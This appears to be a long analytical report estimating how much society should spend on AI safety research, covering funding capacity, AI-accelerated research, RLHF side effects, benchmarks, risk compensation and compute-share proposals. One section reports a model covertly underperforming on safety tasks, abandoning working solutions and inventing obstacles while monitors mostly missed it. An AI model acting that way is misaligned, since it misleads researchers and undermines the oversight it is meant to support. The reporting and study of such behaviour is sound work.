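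Nuclear power is a closer analogy for catastrophic AI risk, since its worst accidents are rare. Suppose 400 reactors have one serious accident every 4,000 reactor-years, or one a decade. If engineers halved that risk, the chance of 20 years without an accident would rise from 14 to 37 percent. Twenty years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that the engineers had succeeded. Regulators instead watch for warning signs such as equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns.

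AI developers can do the same with tests for deception or disobedience, provided these warning signs precede disasters. In nuclear power, engineers know the physical steps that lead from a failed pump to a damaged core. AI researchers know much less about which small failures lead to large ones, so a similar fall in warning signs is weaker evidence that disasters have become less likely.

### How much money the field can absorb

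All of these formulas assume that research has a constant price, but the price rises if a field grows too quickly. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 safety researchers who cost $300,000 each, funders double the budget from $300 million to $600 million. Only 200 more qualified people are available that year, and competition for them raises the cost of every researcher to $500,000. The extra $300 million therefore buys the work of 200 more people, at $1.5 million each, which makes the halving cost of additional research five times as high for that year.

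By March 2025, Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at what is now Coefficient Giving, thought that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. He also noted that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Hiring more grantmakers would fix the staff shortage but may do little about the shortage of projects.

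The amounts have since grown. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. With $300 million, each grantmaker would handle $5 million to $10 million. With $1 billion and no new staff, each would handle $17 million to $33 million. Hazell wants more people to become grantmakers, and points out that grantmakers also create opportunities, for example by finding someone to start an organisation. If that is right, funders can increase the field's absorptive capacity to some extent by paying for more grantmakers.

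Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious safety projects on problems that "no one owns". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That projection covers every cause and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has now done. If a twentieth of the money went to safety research, spending by foundations and other donors would rise by $2 billion a year, to nine times the middle estimate. Under the logarithmic law, an extra dollar given before that increase would do about nine times as much good as one given after it, as long as the field could use the money.

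Much of this money could disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely the leading labs' valuations or revenue were to fall by something like 80 percent within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10 percent and that their own would be higher, if anything. The largest donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so such a fall could shrink their budgets at the same time. Researchers who expect this will be slower to leave secure jobs, which reduces how much funding the field can absorb even while the money is available.

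These limits apply mainly to independent research. In the middle estimate, the labs account for nearly 90% of safety spending, and they can expand safety work quickly by moving computing power from other projects. That will produce useful research only if they have enough people to direct the experiments, or AI that can do some of the directing.

### When AI does the research

AI agents are already changing how much research a dollar buys. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The gain over working without AI should be larger,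 since both groups had an AI assistant. But success on this task could be measured by timing the script, and much safety research has no similar measure.

METR also studied a whole company, Anthropic, by reviewing its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models.

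Readers can't check most of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had not yet reached a conclusion on it. The check could have shown whether safety teams had enough computing power to benefit from the same acceleration.

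To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on discoveries that make better use of that power. If only the discoveries speed up, they must come perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
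2. Discoveries need experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas faster, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a smaller number from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the new code is as good as the old, their total output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. Kwa then uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which research progress is proportional to

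labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A 2.8-fold rise in labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The code may be wordier or less useful than before, which would lower both numbers. AI may also help with other work, which would raise them. Kwa's estimate dates from July, so some of the difference from Cotra's may be real growth.

### The dispute over what caused the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power used for experiments. When AI makes researchers K times as productive, a lab has good reason to give them K times as many chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, labour then accounts for 55 percent of the gain and computing power for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, attributing 44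 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to experimental computing power. AI's share would be larger if chips became much more expensive as Anthropic bought more of them.

Anthropic's progress could also have sped up without any help from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's page of running comments, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. METR itself thought that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all labs fits this explanation fairly well. But METR had internal evidence on the causes that nostalgebraist did not, so the explanation is a stronger reason to doubt the 80 percent figure than to accept zero.

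Tadepalli's point matters for safety research whoever is right about the 80 percent. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive. A safety team whose computing power stays the same produces 2.1 times as much. A capability team that also gets three times the computing power produces 3.5 times as much, so safety falls behind even though AI helps both teams equally. With Greenblatt's exponents, the best division of a fixed budget stays at 55 percent for labour and 45 percent for experiments. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than his formula assumes, a team with more productive researchers should shift its budget towards computing power.

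The same formula shows how automation could change the halving cost. If safety research works like capability research and labs can adjust both inputs at constant prices, making labour 2.8 times as productive cuts the cost of research by a factor of 1.8, and making it ten times as productive cuts the cost by a factor of 3.5. The larger cut would raise the budget from some starting points and lower it from others.

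| Halving cost before | Halving cost after | Optimal spending before | Optimal spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $280 billion | $3.6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $15 trillion | $4.2 trillion | 0 | $6.3 trillion |

In the first case, society gets more safety for less money. In the second, research that was not worth doing becomes worth more than $6 trillion. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most safety research can't conclude from that alone that funders should spend less on it.

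Automation also shortens the time available. If ten years of capability progress happens in five, a field that spends $3.7 billion a year will have spent $18.5 billion instead of $37 billion by the time the danger comes. At a halving cost of $100 billion, it will have removed 12 percent of the mitigable risk instead of 23 percent. Safety research must become twice as productive just to make up for the lost time.

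### A model that did worse work on safety

AI may help safety researchers less than it helps others. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capability research. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

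The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Safety researchers sometimes need to create the behaviour they want to prevent, for instance by teaching a model to evade a monitor so that they can build a better monitor. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the company did not find the exact cause.

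If an AI system supplied all of a safety team's labour and worked at 10/16 of its normal rate, Greenblatt's formula implies that the team would produce 23 percent less, which would raise its halving cost by about 30 percent. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the halving-cost table, and the slowdown may not occur in other companies' models or in safety work that raises no ethical doubts.

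The secrecy could do more damage than the lost output. If a promising method fails only because the model secretly gave up on it, researchers may abandon the right approach and tell others that it doesn't work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a lab that relies on AI for its safety research would have to repeat some experiments with people or with a different model. Those checks take up the time of experienced researchers, who are already in short supply.

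## Subtracting the side effects of safety research

A safety project can prevent harm and still leave society worse off. Its results may help developers build more powerful AI sooner, or they may make AI seem safe enough to use for riskier work. The standard example of safety work that made AI more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

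RLHF trains a model towards goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as giving helpful answers.

1. People compare several of the model's answers and choose the best.
2. A separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers people prefer.
3. Developers train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

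Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 forum post. He argued that more ambitious alignment methods build on RLHF, and that researchers had to try it to learn how it fails. He thought it had added little to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought holding RLHF back could make later progress more abrupt, since people would underestimate what models could do and then catch up quickly.

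One commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. On this view, ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research.

The evidence on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is weak. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that it seemed commercially unviable, but it was only an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, which may explain much of its popularity.

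The two disagreed less about the size of the effect. The commenter put AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter thought the extra money would speed up progress three to five times as much as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general intelligence.

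Christiano also expected that other people would have developed RLHF eventually. If they had done so a year later, the original research accounts for only one year of safety benefits and one year of faster progress. This makes both effects smaller, but it doesn't show which is larger.

### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks can distinguish safety progress from capability progress. "Safetywashing" means presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

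They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, served as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are reversed.

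| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives better answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
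| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to break its rules | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Commits fewer ethical violations in adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's opinions less | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

The 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the top four safety benchmarks are at least as strongly correlated with capability as ordinary capability tests are. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general capability.

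The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy and had a 0.96 correlation with it. A measure that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

These correlations show that a developer could probably raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. An estimate of the harm prevented should therefore leave out any improvement that ordinary progress would have brought anyway. Because the correlations compare different models, they don't show that research on truthfulness makes AI more capable. The negative correlations mark problems that get worse as models improve, where safety research is harder to replace. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything important.

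Later work extends the criticism of benchmarks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) applies the safetywashing charge to the broader use of benchmarks as proxies for ethical standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a model scores 99.9 percent, the 0.1 percent of failures are more informative than the successes, because a safety claim has to rule those failures out.

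A more direct test is to measure a model's capabilities before and after a safety fix. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did this for ten alignment failures, checking whether models kept their ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following. The check was meant to catch losses, and the paper warns that abilities it didn't test may have declined. The same comparison could reveal gains, but it would miss any that appear only when another lab builds on the method.

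### Safer cars and riskier driving

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that car safety rules had led people to drive more dangerously. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he reasoned that a seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who then has less reason to avoid one. From trends in road deaths, he concluded that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

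Other researchers found a much smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and federal vehicle standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but a far larger direct benefit from the safety devices.

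There is better evidence that some compensation occurs. *On the road again*, an article on car insurance, reports that several studies have confirmed it. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites findings that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. It also cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American racing series. After NASCAR required drivers to wear head and neck restraints, serious injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose.

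The racing result may be the better guide to AI labs. Racing drivers know what their equipment does and win by taking risks, while most commuters know only vaguely how much a new safety feature protects them.

### Risk compensation in AI

Suppose AI agents at a group of companies take 1,000 harmful actions a year, and a new monitor blocks 80 percent of them. If the companies don't change how they use the agents, 200 get through. But suppose they trust the monitor, so they check less of the agents' work and assign twice as many risky tasks. Then 400 get through. Harmful actions have fallen by 600 a year instead of 800, so risk compensation has offset a quarter of the monitor's benefit. Risky use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the whole benefit.

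The extra use also has value, just as driving faster gets people home sooner. If the companies bear all the harm, they may well be better off. The concern is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders, as it does on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

A safety method that only looks effective is worse. If the monitor blocked nothing and the companies still doubled their risky use, harmful actions would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Benchmarks that are meant to measure safety but actually measure capability could make a method look effective when it isn't.

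In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes safety progress, which lets people develop more capable AI safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Developers can also compensate for risk, if safety progress makes them less willing to hold back. Gan's racing labs, which speed up when safety research improves, are a theoretical example.

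Growth in AI use does not by itself show risk compensation, because people also use AI more when it becomes cheaper or more capable. The safety improvement must have caused the riskier behaviour. For instance, it would be evidence of risk compensation if customers with a new safety monitor gave the same model more permissions than similar customers without one.

### The net value of two projects

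The social value of a safety project, before subtracting its cost, is

net value = harm prevented − harm from faster progress + ordinary benefits of better AI

The harm prevented should already allow for risk compensation. To put a price on faster progress, suppose that AI poses a 1 percent risk of human extinction in ten years, half of which research could remove at a halving cost of $100 billion. Counting only Americans, bringing that date forward by one week does two kinds of harm:

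- **Less time for research.** At $3.7 billion a year, society loses $71 million of safety research. Each dollar would have prevented about $59 of harm, so the loss is about $4 billion.
- **An earlier catastrophe.** If people die, they die a week sooner. At $250,000 for a year of life, a week is worth $1.6 trillion to 330 million people. A 1 percent chance of losing it costs $16 billion.

The total is about $20 billion a week. Suppose also that better AI will add $520 billion a year to output, so getting it a week sooner is worth $10 billion. The table compares two hypothetical projects, a new training method that makes models more capable and a monitoring method that doesn't.

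| Project ($ billion) | Harm prevented | Harm from faster progress | Ordinary benefits | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring method, no speed-up | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Training method, AI 1 week sooner | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Training method, AI 2 weeks sooner | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Training method, AI 4 weeks sooner | 20 | 80 | 40 | −20 |

The training method is the better project if it speeds up AI by less than a week and a half, but it does more harm than good if it speeds up AI by more than two weeks. Christiano's range for ChatGPT, one to four weeks, includes both thresholds. If risk compensation offset a quarter of the harm prevented, the training method would do more harm than good with a speedup of more than a week and a half.

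The side effect can also become a benefit if safe AI would halve American death rates, as in the earlier example of delayed cures. If each person saved lived ten more years, getting safe AI a week sooner would be worth another $71 billion, for a total of $81 billion. That exceeds the $20 billion of harm, so capability gains would count in the project's favour. The harm from faster progress rises with the risk of extinction, and would exceed $81 billion if that risk were above about 4 percent. People who agree that RLHF brought advanced AI forward by two weeks can therefore disagree about whether that was bad, depending on how they estimate the risk and the benefits.

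How much side effects reduce the optimal budget depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose side effects cancel a quarter of the benefit of every dollar spent on safety research. If marginal returns halve with each doubling of spending, the optimum falls by a quarter, for example from $16 billion to $12 billion a year. In the halving-cost formula, with a halving cost of $100 billion, the optimum falls only from $690 billion to about $650 billion over ten years. Under either assumption, a project with a negative net value should receive nothing.

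*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that committing compute before anyone knows which safety technology will work has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Methods that nobody adopts

A safety method prevents harm only if developers use it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to adopt methods with a low "safety tax", which are easy to add and do little damage to a model's abilities. If the monitoring method slows products down and has only a 20 percent chance of adoption, its expected value falls from $5 billion to $1 billion. A training method that customers like might have a 90 percent chance of adoption, which would make it worth $9 billion if it brought AI forward by one week.

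This is a good reason not to reject every project that helps AI companies make money. But easy adoption also spreads the capability gains. If the training method brought AI forward by four weeks, a 90 percent chance of adoption would mean an expected loss of $18 billion. Companies also have a commercial reason to fund profitable methods themselves, so a foundation's money may make less difference there. Governments can also require a method that no company would choose on its own.

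A safety method can have a low safety tax without making models much more capable. *Alignment Pretraining* adds artificial examples to the data developers already train on, which requires no new algorithm and only marginally affects general capabilities. Success on a larger scale would be harder to separate from capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment problems may hold capability back, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. If so, solving those problems would speed up AI progress, even if no individual safety method made a model more capable.

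### Where accounting rules draw the line

Proposals for slowing AI development need a practical way to separate safety research from capability research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they use for AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Research that advances both safety and capabilities has no obvious category in such a report, and Anthropic left it out of its own safety figure.

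Larsen and Dean count safety research as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, but they also allow non-capability research to have "minimal" effects. A test for deception that slightly improves training would fit both descriptions, and they admit that they can't define capability research crisply. As a safeguard, they propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability category, so that outsiders can see what companies put there. Companies would have a strong reason to stretch that category under the cap that Larsen and Dean model, which limits capability work to 15 percent of compute.

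Westover and Sheffield want a rule that is hard to evade and that experts would mostly apply the same way. The simplest rule that does both would count everything a company does as capability work. They reject it because it would leave no compute for improving safety, and instead exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would consider dropping these exemptions if judging them proved too hard. They don't expect any rule to identify exactly which activities end up improving capability.

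A strict rule can discourage valuable research. If the training method in the table brings AI forward by one week, its net value is twice that of the monitoring method, but a company would have to count it against its capability limit. A company close to the limit might drop the training method and keep the less valuable monitoring method.

The rules can also miss the research with the largest side effects. Early experiments with RLHF used very little compute by today's standards, so Westover and Sheffield's rule would not have covered them. The experiments affected AI progress only years later, when OpenAI applied the method to much larger models. An auditor judging the original experiments by their compute and stated purpose would have had no reason to object.

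## Turning the estimate into a share of AI spending

In a central case, the United States should spend about $63 billion a year on safety research, roughly 17 times the current amount. That is 0.2 percent of US GDP but more than half of what the five largest labs spend on all AI R&D. Other plausible assumptions put the optimum as low as $3 billion, slightly less than current spending, or as high as $500 billion.

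### One budget, several percentages

One percent of US GDP is $330 billion, almost three times the five labs' combined R&D budget of $120 billion. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* takes 1 to 8 percent of GDP from Jones's uncorrected results and converts it to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, although 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion on the same GDP figure. Even if the labs spent their entire R&D budget on safety, it would cover less than half of the lower figure, so governments would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

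The cost of meeting a minimum share of AI R&D depends on where the money comes from. If S is safety spending and C is all other AI R&D, safety's share is S / (S + C). At the five labs, C is now about $117 billion. Raising the share to a third takes $40 billion if the labs cut other research to pay for it, and $58 billion if they leave other research alone.

The same budget also becomes a smaller share as the industry grows. If C tripled next year, a $63 billion safety budget would fall from 35 to 15 percent of R&D. If a legislator converted this year's optimal dollar amount into a permanent percentage, the law could soon require several times the intended amount.

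A share of the five labs' R&D is also not the same share of the world's, because universities, smaller companies and Chinese developers do AI research too. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### The full estimate in three cases

The estimate has two parts, a budget for everyday safety and a budget for catastrophic risk. Everyday safety covers the failures that ordinary product research can prevent, and its optimal budget comes from the measured returns on ordinary R&D. The budget for catastrophic risk comes from the value of the lives at stake and the cost of halving the risk. This second budget needs no adjustment for spillovers or racing because it is based directly on the harm.

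| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction within ten years | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Value to Americans of removing half of it | $1.1 trillion | $11 trillion | $56 trillion |
| Halving cost | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Benefit lost to side effects | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Multiplier for everyday safety | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Labs' safety spending that is commercial | Half | Half | All |

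The central case works as follows.

1. Total spending is $3.7 billion a year, of which the labs spend $3.3 billion. Half of the labs' spending, $1.65 billion, is commercial.
2. Multiplying that by 4 gives $6.6 billion for everyday safety. Subtracting a quarter for side effects leaves $5 billion.
3. Side effects also lower the value of removing the mitigable risk of extinction from $11 trillion to $8.25 trillion.
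4. With a halving cost of $100 billion, the first dollar prevents 8,250 × ln 2 / 100, or about $57 of harm.
5. The best total is (100 / ln 2) × ln 57 billion dollars. This is $584 billion over ten years, or $58 billion a year.
6. The two parts add up to $63 billion a year. Some research serves both purposes, so the sum may be up to $5 billion too high.
7. Dividing by $3.7 billion gives an underfunding ratio of 17.

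| Result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday safety, per year | $3 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Catastrophic risk, per year | 0 | $58 billion | $486 billion |
| **Optimal spending, per year** | **$3 billion** | **$63 billion** | **$496 billion** |
| Compared with the labs' current R&D | 2.6% | 53% | 413% |
| Share of R&D if other research stays the same | 2.6% | 35% | 81% |
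| Compared with AI investment ($1 trillion) | 0.3% | 6.3% | 50% |
| Compared with US GDP ($33 trillion) | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| **Underfunding ratio** | **0.8** | **17** | **134** |

In the low case, society already spends slightly too much. A 5 percent risk and a halving cost of about $11 trillion would put the optimum above the high case, at $1.5 trillion a year, or almost 5 percent of GDP.

The field has too few researchers and projects to spend $63 billion well next year. But in this formula the danger comes at the end of the decade, so only the total spent by then matters. A budget that starts at $3.7 billion and grows by just under 60 percent a year would reach the same ten-year total as spending $63 billion every year.

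### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the central case at a time.

| Change | Optimal spending per year | Underfunding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $63 billion | 17 |
| Halving cost of $10 billion | $14 billion | 4 |
| Halving cost of $1 trillion | $257 billion | 69 |
| Halving cost of $10 trillion | $5 billion | 1.3 |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% | $30 billion | 8 |
| Extinction risk of 5% | $87 billion | 23 |
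| Danger comes in 5 years | $122 billion | 33 |
| No side effects | $69 billion | 19 |
| Current spending of $1.7 billion | $61 billion | 36 |
| Current spending of $9.2 billion | $71 billion | 8 |

The halving cost has the largest effect. Raising it from $100 billion to $1 trillion increases the optimum from $63 billion to $257 billion, just under halfway to the high case. Raising the risk to 5 percent as well increases the optimum to $491 billion, although the higher risk alone would increase it only to $87 billion.

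The same increase in the halving cost has the opposite effect when the risk is small. Lowering the risk to 0.1 percent reduces the optimum from $63 billion to $30 billion. If the halving cost then rises to $1 trillion, the first dollar prevents only 57 cents of harm, so optimal spending on catastrophic risk falls to zero. A budget debate that considers only the chance of extinction therefore omits the halving cost, which matters more.

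The estimate of current spending barely affects the optimum, but it changes the ratio more than fourfold. Audited accounts from the labs would resolve much of that uncertainty, but they would not help much in estimating the halving cost.

### American and worldwide benefits

The estimate counts benefits to Americans, and almost all of the $3.7 billion is American spending. The $1 trillion in AI investment, however, is worldwide.

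A worldwide estimate needs worldwide figures for both optimal and actual spending. Halving a 1 percent risk is worth around $40 trillion to the whole world, which raises the central optimum from $63 billion to $82 billion a year. If developers and governments outside the United States spend another $1 billion on safety research, worldwide spending is $4.7 billion and the ratio is 82 / 4.7, or 17, the same as the American ratio. Dividing the worldwide optimum by American spending alone would give 22.

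Counting the whole world matters far more in the low case. The first dollar would prevent only 57 cents of harm in the United States, so a government that counted only its own citizens would be right to spend nothing on catastrophic risk. Counting harm worldwide would raise the benefit of that dollar to $2.08 and the optimal spending from zero to $106 billion a year.

### A third, a fifth and a quarter

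Several groups have proposed a share for safety without estimating its benefits in dollars. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use, because they wanted this funding to be comparable to funding for capabilities. That third would also cover work on ethical use that isn't safety research.

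A third of R&D would cost the five labs $40 billion to $58 billion a year, close to the central estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because the optimal share depends on the assumed halving cost. It would be 11 percent with a halving cost of $10 billion and 69 percent with one of $1 trillion.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent applied only to the compute the company had secured by that July, spread over four years. If OpenAI used that amount in the first year and then tripled its compute each year, it would use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27, or 40 times that amount, over the four years. Keeping the pledge would take 0.2 of the original amount each year, or 0.8 altogether, which is 2 percent of the total. OpenAI did not keep the pledge. In May 2024 it disbanded the team meant to receive the compute, when the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to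 get computing power. OpenAI published no calculation behind the 20 percent figure.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. It would require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. Labs would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A lab that labeled capability research as safety research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat. However, labs might keep their best models and code out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the results less relevant.

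The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage even if labs spent all of it on capability. It would rise to 25 percent once the publication rules worked. AI Futures Project calculates how its minimums would slow AI progress, but the percentages are tentative judgments it reached in about a week.

These proposals use different denominators. The table converts them to a common one, assuming that R&D takes 60 percent of compute unless a proposal specifies the share itself.

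| Proposal | Stated share | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 *Science* article | A third of R&D budgets | 33% |
| OpenAI's pledge | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | About 3% |
| AI Futures Project, at first | 5% of all compute | 8% |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25% of all compute | 83% |

A quarter of all compute is thus a much larger share of research than a third of R&D, but it costs a similar amount. The five labs' compute costs about $160 billion a year, so a quarter is $40 billion. The starting minimum of 5 percent would cost $8 billion, nearly three times the middle estimate of what the labs now spend on safety compute.

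### Gan's model of a lab's compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates the effects of different shares. Gan models one lab during an 18-month takeoff period, which ends when AI outperforms top experts. The lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

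Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying models it has already released. The monthly danger, or hazard, is

(state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S)

State risk comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up over time. Step risk comes from making models more capable, so it depends on how far capability advances and not on how long that takes. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period and calculates the probability of catastrophe as

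1 − e^(−total hazard)

Each time S rises by 0.69, all later danger halves. That rise takes about eight months at a 5 percent share and about six months at 14.8 percent, so tripling the share speeds up learning by only about a third.

The lab may take up to 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If it takes the same share of compute from them throughout, safety's share of its compute rises to 14.8 percent. The lab can do better by devoting more than a third of its compute to safety at the start and returning to 5 percent halfway through the advance in capability.

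| Plan | Safety's share of compute | If full speed means 75% risk | If full speed means 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| More safety compute, constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| More safety compute, mostly early | Over 33%, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

The falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent are the same result on two scales, because the early plan removes 49 percent of the total hazard in both. Both are scenarios, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from AI Futures Project, which offered it as an illustration and stressed its uncertainty.

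### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also removes 25 percent more hazard than taking that point from the compute that serves customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives.

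But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will give up when the takeoff period ends. If customers can use all of that compute, their share jumps to 95 percent, so they lose a lot from the delay and should give up compute now. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45 percent, and capability research should give up compute as well. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. Below that, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers.

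Gan shows that this answer can easily change. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute instead of 50, cutting it should be worthwhile regardless of how much customers can use later. Anthropic devotes 73 percent of its compute spending to work that does not serve paying customers, which suggests cutting capability research. But not all of that spending is on research, so capability research's true share could be below 64 percent.

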